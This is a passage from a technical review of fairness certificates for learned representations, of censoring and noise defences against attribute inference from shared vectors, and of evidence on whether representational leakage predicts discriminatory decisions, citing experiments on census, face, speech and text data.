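These experiments did not produce certificates either. Gupta and colleagues usually gave the contrastive term twice its proper weight because this worked better, but the quantity they minimized is then no longer an upper bound on the leak. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, also noted that the contrastive estimate reuses the same records in ways that make its samples dependent. When they tried it, it tended to underestimate the leak.

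### Encoders that can be run backwards

Fair Normalizing Flows, by Balunović and colleagues, makes the best observer's accuracy computable by using a normalizing flow as the encoder. A normalizing flow is a network of invertible steps, so each vector comes from exactly one input. The probability density at a vector is the density at its input divided by the factor by which the encoder stretches the space around the input.

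The method uses one flow for men and another for women. Suppose a man's application has a density of 0.6, and the men's encoder maps it to a vector, stretching the space there by a factor of 2. The density of men at that vector is then 0.3. If the density of women there is 0.2 and the groups are equal in size, the best observer guesses "man" and is right 60% of the time. Averaging this accuracy over many sampled vectors gives an estimate of B. To estimate the total variation distance to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, Balunović and colleagues' formula requires about 22,000 samples from each group.

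Training pulls the two groups' distributions together while keeping the vectors useful for the task. If the data consist only of categories, the developer can do this without a neural network by ranking the possible records by how common they are in each group, then giving records with the same rank the same vector. For example, suppose three kinds of application make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the men's applications and 10%, 30% and 60% of the women's. Matching these kinds by rank reduces the distance between the groups from 0.40 to 0.10. But this matching may also give a qualified man and an unqualified woman the same vector. Balunović and colleagues therefore compute a second matching that only pairs records with the same predicted task label, and choose between the two matchings at random to balance accuracy against leakage.

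On the Adult data, the calculated ceiling on any observer's accuracy was 61.12%, and the strongest attack tested reached 59.56%. By the 2B − 1 formula, that ceiling limits the demographic parity gap to 0.22. Income could be predicted from the vectors with 84.4% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the three adversarial methods tested, all of which leaked far more. The loss of accuracy was larger on a crime dataset, where reducing the distance between the groups from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

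The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimated distribution of the original records. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimated distribution is within 0.1 of the true one in total variation distance, the true distance between the groups' vectors exceeds the calculated distance by at most 0.2. On the Adult data, errors of that size would raise the ceiling from 61% to 71%. They acknowledge that the error often can't be calculated, so they tested the ceilings by training neural networks to attack many of their encoders. The networks' accuracy stayed close to or below the calculated ceilings. This supports the estimates, but as with any probe, a better attack might have exceeded a ceiling.

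They also removed uninformative features to make the distribution easier to estimate, and they warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored for high-dimensional data. They suggest that regulators could set rules for companies to follow when estimating these distributions.

Choosing the right flow requires knowing each applicant's gender, both in training and in use, so an employer that doesn't collect gender could not use this method. Moyer and colleagues' encoder needs the attribute only during training, which they note is helpful where collecting or sharing protected data is expensive or legally risky.

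### Counting people in cells

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, set out five requirements for a practical certificate:

1. It must hold with high probability for the dataset the developer actually has, not just on average across possible datasets.
2. It must account for the dataset's limited size. A limit that becomes exact only with infinite data is not enough.
3. It must not assume anything about the data's distribution, as Fair Normalizing Flows does when it relies on estimated densities.
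4. It must cover every classifier a buyer could use, not just one family.
5. Developers must be able to compute it on real data and get a value below 1, since no parity gap can exceed 1 anyway.

They argue that no earlier method met all five. Their method, FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), does so by limiting the encoder to a finite number of outputs. It sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. A buyer can't tell apart two people in the same cell, so the only demographic information left is the mix of groups in each cell, which the developer can find by counting.

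Suppose an encoder sorts applicants into three cells.

| Cell | Share of men | Share of women | Best guess | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Man | 0.5 of the men |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either | 0.3 of one group |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Woman | 0.3 of the women |

The best balanced accuracy is B = ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55, so the demographic parity gap is at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. An employer reaches this limit by inviting only the people in cell 1, who make up 50% of the men and 40% of the women.

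The shares come from a sample and may differ from those in the population. FARE therefore calculates upper limits in three steps, using separate data for each. It limits the error in the overall proportions of men and women, then the error in the mix within each cell, and finally the error in the cell sizes. The probability that at least one of these limits is wrong is at most 5%.

Sampling error can be large compared with the gap. If the job board has 10,000 applicants for each step, half of them women, and their shares match the table exactly, the certificate is about 0.18 instead of 0.10. With a million applicants for each step, it falls to about 0.11. Using more cells also weakens the certificate, because each cell contains fewer people.

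FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which divides people by one feature at a time. Like an ordinary tree, it chooses splits that separate people with different task labels, but it also favours splits that keep the demographic groups mixed. A setting determines how much weight the mixing receives. The resulting cells are easy to interpret. In one tree trained on American census data, a cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

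In the Health data, the attribute was whether a patient was at least 60. A classifier trained on one FARE representation predicted a measure of the patient's other illnesses with 79.3% accuracy. Its demographic parity gap was 26.2 points, and the certified upper limit was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below the certified limit.

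A certificate of 39.1 points is valid, but it permits a lot of unfairness and allows an observer to guess a patient's age group with a balanced accuracy of up to 70%. Jovanović and colleagues could obtain lower certificates by accepting lower accuracy. The table shows how the maximum number of cells affected the result with two groups of settings, one favouring fairness and the other accuracy.

| Settings | Maximum cells | Task accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
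|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Favouring fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Favouring accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Favouring accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

With the settings that favoured accuracy, allowing 50 cells instead of 3 shrank the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. Part of the increase comes from sampling error, but part may be real, because the measured gap describes one classifier trained for accuracy, while the certificate must also cover hostile employers.

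FARE's accuracy was close to that of methods without certificates. Across the main experiments, its most accurate representations came within 1.5 points of a classifier that used the original records. It trained on California census data in 3 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for Fair Normalizing Flows and 57 minutes for Gupta and colleagues' method. Jovanović and colleagues also used representations of the Health data to predict diagnoses that FARE had not been trained to predict. When they allowed a gap of up to 0.20, FARE often lost more accuracy than its competitors. For one diagnosis, the measured gap was at most 0.05, but the certified upper limit was 0.57.

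The certificate procedure works with any encoder that has a finite number of outputs, but finding a good encoder is difficult. Jovanović and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which groups similar records without considering the protected attribute. Both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with the decision tree.

### Letting the user set the limit

FARE calculates a certificate after training, so a developer who needs a particular limit must adjust the settings and retrain until the certificate meets it. Trying many trees on the same data and publishing the lowest certificate would undermine the 95% confidence level, because each additional tree makes it more likely that one of them looks fairer than it is.

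Luo, Hoag and Thomas designed FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), which lets the user choose the largest acceptable demographic parity gap and the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. FRG trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data and tests it on another. If the test shows with enough confidence that the encoder meets the limit, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't test another candidate on the same data.

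The 2023 version tests an upper bound on mutual information. It uses Gupta and colleagues' formula to convert the user's limit on the gap into a limit on information. For a gap of 0.20 on the Adult data, this gives 0.0044 nats, or 0.0064 bits. The bound covers everything the vector contains about the person, so the encoder can keep at most 0.0064 bits about gender, income, education and everything else combined. FRG found encoders that passed and kept the gap near zero, but income predictions were poor. Luo and colleagues call the limit overly conservative.

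They therefore tried a practical version with a much looser limit, based on encoders that had small gaps in earlier runs. For a gap of 0.08 on the Adult data, they raised the limit on information to 0.32 in natural units, about 450 times what the formula allows. At that level, the formula does not rule out even the maximum gap of 1. The measured gaps stayed below 0.08 in at least 90% of runs, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

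*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bound on information with an adversary. After training a candidate encoder, the researchers freeze it and train a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute. They then measure this classifier's demographic parity gap on held-out data and calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. If this confidence limit is below the limit set by the user, their method, FRG, returns the encoder.

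They tested this version on the Adult, Health and California census data, allowing a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. On the Adult data, the limits on the gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. In 20 runs per setting, FRG exceeded the limit at most 10% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the comparison methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when the classifier was used to predict the protected attribute. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limits, and its predictions tended to be less accurate when the limit was small.

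Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%, because even if none of them exceeded the limit, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the classifier used in the test is the best possible adversary. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and approximate the best adversary with a trained one. The confidence limit accounts for the chance that the held-out sample is unrepresentative, but not for the chance that a different classifier could extract more. The 2025 version therefore adds a careful statistical test to Elazar and Goldberg's advice to train a fresh probe, but it doesn't solve the problem that made a certificate necessary. It fails Jovanović and colleagues' fourth requirement because it covers every classifier only if none is better than the one that was trained.

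Despite this weakness, the adversary makes FRG's vectors much more useful than those of the strict 2023 version. A developer who knows roughly what buyers will do with the vectors may prefer FRG to FARE. A job board facing hostile buyers would have to rely on FARE, the only one of these methods whose limit holds without an assumption about the data's distribution or the buyer's classifier.

### What the certificates leave out

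Almost all of these results come from tables of personal records, such as census and insurance data, with a modest number of features. The main exception is the 2023 version of FRG, which Luo and colleagues also tested on face photographs, but only with the looser limit that had no formal guarantee. None of these experiments certified a text encoder like those Elazar and Goldberg studied. A developer could sort a language model's vectors into cells and apply FARE's calculation, but each cell would have to combine many different texts, and the poor results with k-means suggest that ordinary clustering would not be enough.

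The certificates also assume that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every possible population, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results became somewhat worse. A job board whose applicants change from year to year would need to collect new data and recalculate the certificate.

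Each certificate covers only the attributes that the developer has named and recorded. A certificate for gender does not limit leakage of race, and separate certificates for gender and race do not cover Black women as a group. FARE can handle several groups by comparing every pair, which Jovanović and colleagues demonstrated with three racial groups. But the number of comparisons grows from 3 for three groups to 45 for ten, and the developer must divide the allowed probability of error among them. Smaller groups also have fewer people in each cell, which makes the certificate weaker for them.

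## Does censoring protect privacy when representations are shared?

Censoring a representation means trying to remove information about chosen traits before sharing it. In experiments, censoring made those traits harder to infer but often left much of the information in place, and it did not protect any other traits. Adding random noise has worked better in some tests, but noise strong enough to guarantee that an observer cannot infer any trait also hides the information the task needs.

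### The phone and the server

In the earlier example of a video interview, the applicant's phone runs the encoder and sends the vector to a server, which scores the answers. Engineers call this arrangement model partitioning. *InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) assumes the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning it computes the scores correctly but its operator tries to infer traits from the vectors. To infer race, the operator needs recordings of people whose race is known and a way to run the encoder on them. The operator can then train a classifier on the resulting vectors and apply it to the vectors that applicants send.

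Privacy is harder to protect through censoring than fairness, because researchers measure unfairness as an average over groups, while each correct inference by a hostile observer can harm someone. If men and women are equally common, a balanced accuracy of 53% limits the demographic parity gap to 0.06, which an employer might find acceptable. But the same accuracy could mean that the vectors reveal gender with certainty for 6% of people, or 600 of 10,000 applicants, and nothing about the gender of the rest.

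The observer may also receive many vectors from the same person. If each vector allows a correct guess 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 vectors is right about 85% of the time.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call it "overlearning" when a model learns traits that its task does not need. For example, they trained a network to distinguish men's faces from women's, and a probe could predict race from its vectors. Gender and race were almost unrelated in the data, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

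They tried two kinds of censoring, adversarial training and an information-theoretic method that minimizes the upper bound derived by Moyer and colleagues. The observer had a labelled dataset half the size of the training set, and its classifier had the same architecture as the training adversary. The table shows how often the observer inferred the hidden trait in five of their seven datasets. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

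| Task | Hidden trait | Guessing | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic | Task accuracy in the same three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 53.30% | 90.38%, 90.15%, 88.15% |
| Gender from faces | Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 10.61% | 98.77%, 97.90%, 97.66% |
| Illness from health records | Age group | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 26.60% | 84.33%, 80.16%, 82.63% |
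| Age from tweets | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% | – | 76.22%, 57.97%, – |
| Indoor or outdoor photograph | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 2.29% | 91.41%, 90.84%, 89.82% |

Adversarial training removed almost half of the race leak with little loss in task performance. It was much less effective at hiding identity. The observer could still identify the person in 30% of the photographs, choosing among 500 people. On tweets, censoring lowered accuracy by 18 points for predicting age but by only 4 points for identifying authors.

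The information-theoretic method hid identity and scene type much better than adversarial training did, but not race, possibly because it limits the total information the vector contains about the input. Identifying one of 500 people takes about 9 bits, while race takes about 2, so such a limit can prevent identification and still leave room for race.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearned information "cannot be suppressed by censoring". That is too strong for the scene photographs, where the information-theoretic method brought the observer's accuracy to within a point of guessing and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. Stronger censoring did not solve the problem on the other datasets. A heavier adversarial penalty reduced task accuracy and made identity and authorship only slightly harder to infer, if at all. It also made race easier to infer from faces.

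### Undoing the censoring

Song and Shmatikov also developed an attack called de-censoring. The observer first trains a network to predict the hidden trait from the original inputs, such as photographs, so that the network's internal features are useful for predicting the trait. The observer then trains a small second network to turn each censored vector into the features that the first network computes from the same input, and trains a classifier to predict the trait from the second network's output. To attack a new person, the observer needs only that person's censored vector.

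For representations censored by adversarial training, de-censoring raised the accuracy of inferring race from 53.28% to 59.38%, less than 3 points below the uncensored result. Accuracy for identity rose from 30.23% to 40.37%. The paper reports this gain as 12.24 points, but the two accuracies differ by 10.14. The gains against information-theoretic censoring were smaller, at 1 point for race and 6 for identity.

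The transformation cannot add information about the person, but it can make existing information easier to use, as decryption does. It probably helps because it learns from a whole vector of useful features for each photograph, while an ordinary probe learns from only one label. The 40.37% is also higher than the 33.65% that the ordinary probe achieved on uncensored vectors, so the lower figure probably understates what those vectors reveal.

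An observer who obtains the encoder can adapt it to a new purpose. Song and Shmatikov retrained the gender classifier to identify people, using 4% as much data as the original training set. It was 15 points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data. Censoring the final layers didn't prevent this, because the observer could build on earlier ones. Censoring the early layers mostly prevented it, but the strongest setting lowered accuracy on the original task by 20 to 45 points.

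### Traits that nobody listed

Every censoring method described so far needs a list of traits to remove and training data in which those traits vary. Song and Shmatikov tested what happens without that variation by training gender classifiers on faces of a single race. They then applied each classifier's encoder to faces of four races and trained a probe to infer race from the resulting vectors.

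| Race of the faces used to train the encoder | Accuracy of inferring race |
|---|---|
| White | 61.95% |
| Black | 61.99% |
| Asian | 60.85% |
| Indian | 60.81% |
| All races | 62.18% |

An encoder trained on data from people of only one race revealed race almost as well as one trained on data from all the races. An adversary could not have prevented this, because it can't learn to tell races apart when everyone in the training data has the same race.

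Song and Shmatikov attribute the result to general-purpose features. They compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict race or identity, and found that the early layers learned very similar features early in training. Features that describe faces well enough to determine gender can also be used to determine race. As with text, an untrained network might preserve some of this information too, so the model had not necessarily learned about race.

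Song and Shmatikov conclude that no list of forbidden attributes can be complete, because nobody can enumerate everything a model has learned. This is a problem for laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organizations to disclose why they collect data. A company may be unable to say what else its model could be used to infer. Song and Shmatikov recommend that regulators control how organizations use models rather than what the models learn.

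The evidence for this conclusion is stronger than the evidence that censoring fails for attributes it was told to remove. Newer erasure methods, such as Obliviator, have reduced probe accuracy on such attributes to close to chance, but they also need labels for each attribute.

### Newer evidence from voices and text

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* tested gradient reversal on recordings of 11,209 English speakers. The encoder's task was speaker verification, or deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A nonlinear probe identified gender 91% of the time before removal and 70% of the time with the strongest adversary. Verification got much worse, with AUROC falling from 0.83 with the weakest adversary to 0.62 with the strongest.

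The drop in gender accuracy is hard to interpret because 80% of the speakers were men, so always guessing "man" would score higher than 70%. The gender scores listed for the two weakest adversaries are identical to the original encoder's, so they probably do not measure the effect of mild censoring. The nonlinear probe's accuracy rose after gradient reversal, from 45% to about 47% for age and from 30% to 41% for accent. These age and accent scores are also lower than always guessing the most common group would achieve.

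A second design split the vector into a demographic part and a remainder, and used only the remainder for verification. A linear probe identified gender from the remainder 58% to 70% of the time, but verification accuracy was close to chance. Some conflict between hiding gender and verifying speakers is unavoidable, because anyone who recognizes a known speaker from a vector also learns that speaker's gender.

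Text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and chatbots use to find relevant documents, have similar problems. Tragoudaras and Aslanidis (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, reproduced an earlier finding that an observer can reconstruct sentences from their embeddings. The observer can then infer whatever the wording reveals about the writer.

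Keeping the encoder secret may not prevent such attacks. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without any text that both had encoded. The translation works because different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. They compared translated embeddings of medical records with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. For one pair of encoders, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation. Across all pairs, the success rate ranged from 9% to 90%, and for some closely related encoders the untranslated embeddings worked better. The attack needs many embeddings. In a test with one pair of encoders, 50,000 worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 were far too few. The attack recovered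 what a document was about, not the demographics of its author.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, inferred demographics from a language model's recurrent state. This is a fixed-size block of numbers in which some recent models store part of a conversation so that they don't have to process the earlier text again. The researchers fed a model comments by 300 people and sampled 0.17% of the numbers in its state. From these they estimated the age of people left out of the training data for their predictor with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. They also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than a constant guess.

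Fu and colleagues estimated age from the power consumption of the processor running the model, without seeing any of the model's numbers. The error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median. The observer had to be able to send repeated requests to the person's session. These experiments used synthetic authors, so real people's comments may reveal more or less about their writers.

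### Adding noise

Zheng and Li have the device add random noise to each vector before sending it. During training, the encoder learns how much noise to add to each number, with a penalty on the estimated mutual information between the vector and the trait. They tested it on the same kinds of data as Song and Shmatikov, using both an ordinary probe and de-censoring as attacks. The table shows the more successful attack.

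| Hidden trait | No defence | Adversarial training | Learned noise | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race from faces | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Gender from faces | 82.6% | 78.7% | 61.4% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Author of a tweet | 47.1% | 36.6% | 26.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

Noise hid all three traits better than adversarial training did, with little or no loss in task performance, and de-censoring the noised representations barely helped an observer. But noise did not remove the traits, since an observer still identified gender 61% of the time and picked a tweet's author out of 22 people about a quarter of the time.

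Zheng and Li also prove a limit on any observer's accuracy. For a trait with two equally common values and a leak of I bits, it is

accuracy ≤ ½ × [1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²)]

A leak of 0.03 bits limits accuracy to 62%, close to the 60% possible in the earlier example of a single digit. However, the formula requires the true mutual information, and training reduces only an approximation calculated from small batches of data. The method therefore doesn't certify this limit, and it still needs a list of traits.

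Simpler kinds of noise don't need a list, but an observer who knows about the noise can partly remove it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a common defence that adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to every number in a text embedding. They reconstructed short texts and scored the overlap with the original words from 0 to 1. The scores for one encoder were:

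| Vectors | Attack | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Standard | 0.87 |
| With noise | Trained on clean vectors | 0.50 |
| With noise | Trained on noisy vectors | 0.58 |
| With noise | Removes noise first | 0.77 |

The noise looked effective against the standard attack, but much of the protection disappeared once the attack included a network trained to remove noise. Training this network required no clean vectors, only the size of the noise, which an observer can estimate to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times. Doubling the noise lowered the score only to 0.72. These experiments measured how well the attack recovered words, so they do not directly show how well the noise hides the writer's gender or race.

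Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an observer can undo this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a randomized output can depend on its input. Two versions protect different people. Central differential privacy relies on a trusted organization that holds everyone's data and adds noise to what it publishes. If the organization trains a model this way, it limits what the model reveals about people in the training data, but not what a vector reveals about a new applicant. Local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before sending anything, does cover the applicant. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding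 Inversion Attacks*, define it by requiring, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs,

probability of an output in the set given x ≤ e^ε × probability given x′

The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. Averaging over all the men's and women's applications gives the same inequality for the two groups. If the groups are equally common, an observer who sees a vector can therefore be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure of the applicant's gender. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

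Unlike censoring, this guarantee covers every trait, listed or not, and every observer, whatever classifier they use, and it holds for each person rather than on average. It therefore rules out cases where a few people are fully exposed.

The guarantee also limits the server's accuracy on the task, because the task label is itself a trait. By the same formula, if half the applicants are qualified, the server needs an ε of at least 2.2 to judge 90% of them correctly. An ε that large also allows an observer to infer gender with 90% accuracy. The ε values add up over repeated use, so ten vectors from one person, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 1. The guarantee limits only what the vectors add to an observer's knowledge, so it can't protect someone whose gender is already public.

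Researchers working with text therefore often use a weaker version, metric differential privacy, which replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs. Similar texts remain hard to tell apart, but very different ones may be easy to distinguish. A man's application and a woman's can be far apart, so this version may do little to protect gender.

In practice, the guarantee may be too weak to be meaningful even for similar texts. The usual method adds noise in a random direction, and for a vector of n numbers the average length of the noise is n/ε. If the embeddings have 768 numbers and a length of 1, ε must be at least 768 to keep the average noise no longer than the embedding. For two texts whose embeddings are only 0.01 apart, the guarantee then doesn't rule out an observer telling them apart more than 99.9% of the time. The actual protection may be much better, but only experiments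 can show whether it is.

Tsai and colleagues try to preserve more of the text's meaning by concentrating the noise in part of the embedding. The user lists the words to protect, such as diseases or people's names. The method compares texts with and without those words to find which numbers in the embedding change, then adds most of the noise to those numbers. In tests on six datasets, this reduced leakage and kept the embeddings more useful than two methods that add noise evenly. But this method also depends on a list, and numbers that seem unrelated to the listed words may receive almost no noise. For differences confined to those numbers, the exponent in the privacy guarantee can be 1,000 times larger than with evenly spread noise. If the writer's gender can be inferred from those numbers, the method does little to hide it.

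## Does leakage predict discriminatory decisions?

If a representation contains no information about gender, every decision based on it alone satisfies demographic parity. But a classifier can also satisfy demographic parity when its decisions are based on a representation that reveals everyone's gender. Researchers who measured both leakage and disparities in decisions have mostly found a weak or inconsistent relationship between them. In several recent experiments, though, erasing race or gender from representations made decisions more equal.

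### What a leak allows and what a classifier does

Suppose each applicant's vector contains two numbers. The first, z₁, is 1 for men and −1 for women. The second, z₂, is a qualification score with the same distribution in both groups. An employer's model computes

score = 0 × z₁ + 1 × z₂

and invites everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. A probe can identify everyone's gender from z₁, but the model gives that number no weight, so the employer invites the same share of men and women. A second employer with the same vectors could put all the weight on z₁ and invite only men. The leak shows what the second employer could do, but not what the first one does.

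For the same reason, 2B − 1 is only an upper limit on the demographic parity gap. If the best observer's balanced accuracy is 88%, the gap can be anything from 0 to 0.76, so the employer learns almost nothing about how close its decisions are to parity. If the limit were 0.02, the employer could conclude that they are close.

To guarantee equalized odds, the encoder would have to hide gender separately among the qualified applicants and among the unqualified ones.

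### Eight training methods compared

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) measured leakage and fairness in classifiers trained with eight methods. One task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with dialect standing in for race. The other was to predict people's professions from short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. To measure leakage, they trained a neural network to predict the protected attribute from each classifier's final vectors. To measure fairness, they used the true-positive gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of examples with a given label that the classifier labels correctly. They combined the gaps for all the labels by taking their root mean square.

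Two of the methods used contrastive learning, which pulls together the vectors of examples with the same task label and pushes apart those from the same demographic group. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: race leakage | Tweets: true-positive gap | Biographies: gender leakage | Biographies: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.9% | 38.8 points | 98.0% | 14.9 points |
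| Null-space projection | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive, all examples together | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within each task label | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |
| Resampling the training data | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Reweighting the training data | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Giving the model the attribute | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |

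Resampling cut the gap on tweets by three quarters without changing the leak. The last method gave the model each author's group and balanced the training data to keep the model from using the group as a cue for sentiment. This method leaked the group completely, yet it was among the fairest on both tasks. On the biographies, the method with the smallest leak had the largest gap.

Shen and colleagues report that low leakage and fair decisions have a correlation of 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. They used 100,000 random points per dataset, drawn from distributions fitted to the training runs, but these points add no evidence beyond the eight methods. The last method also breaks the link between leakage and fairness by design. Without it, the averages in the table give a correlation between leakage and the true-positive gap of 0.25 for tweets and −0.50 for biographies. Seven methods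 are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these results give no reason to expect a reliable correlation.

The study's results do not contradict the guarantee for complete removal, which concerns demographic parity. The study did not measure demographic parity, and no method removed the attribute completely.

### Retraining can bring unfairness back

A fair classifier on top of a leaky representation may not stay fair. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using four versions of the training data. They then froze everything except the final classification layer, which they retrained on the original data.

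They measured leakage by compression, which is the number of bits needed to record everyone's gender without the vectors, divided by the number needed when a probe can use them. A value of 1 means the vectors do not help. For fairness, the table shows how strongly the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates in each profession correlates with the share of women in that profession. A correlation of zero means the model's errors do not follow the gender stereotype.

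| Training data | Gender compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Women or men duplicated to balance each profession | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Women or men dropped to balance each profession | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the correlation but hardly reduced the leakage, and retraining the final layer restored most of the bias. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. When they trained only the final layer on the balanced data and left the language model unchanged, the correlation was 0.15. Changing the final layer alone can therefore make decisions much fairer without changing how much the vectors leak.

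They conclude that a developer can use compression as a warning that bias will return. The table supports this for the model trained with dropped examples. But after retraining, that model and the one trained without gendered words had almost the same correlation, 0.70 and 0.71, although the first leaked far more. On this measure, leakage predicted how much the bias would change but not how large it would be.

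Across nine measures of unfairness in predicting professions, compression explained 0% to 35% of the variation before retraining and 5% to 57% afterwards. In coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to, it explained 82% of the variation in how much worse the model did on sentences that contradict occupational stereotypes.

The coreference probe predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession from the vector for a word such as "secretary", not anyone's actual gender. This is close to what the outcome test measures, which makes the result less surprising. The text used to measure internal bias also matters. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated a correlation test from this study but measured internal bias on a different dataset from the task's own, the strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

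### Stereotyped word associations

Much of the earlier debate concerned a different internal measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT measures stereotyped associations by comparing how close male and female words are to words about subjects such as careers and family. It does not measure how accurately a probe can recover a person's gender.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues altered word vectors to weaken or strengthen the associations that the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, then used the vectors for coreference resolution and hate speech detection. Across hundreds of English and Spanish models, WEAT had a moderately high correlation with unfair performance in a handful of conditions. In most conditions, the correlation was absent or negative.

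Part of the mismatch arose because the two tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks' own test data. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

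*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and also found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of metric, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023), Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argue that the two properties are independent.

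A causal link can exist within one model even when the correlation across models is weak. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) describes an experiment in which altering the gender information in an LSTM language model's input embeddings changed the bias in its later behaviour. This is more direct evidence than a correlation that a model uses the information, but it covers only one layer of one model.

### Decisions after erasure

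Erasure experiments can test the link more directly, because researchers measure the same model's decisions before and after removing the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* includes such a test on DeepMoji's vectors for tweets. The table shows the results for balanced data and for the 80% split described earlier, in which dialect and sentiment were correlated.

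| Race probe's accuracy | Parity gap, balanced | True-positive gap, balanced | Parity gap, 80% split | True-positive gap, 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.375 | 0.382 |
| 75% | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| 65% | 0.028 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 55% | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.092 |

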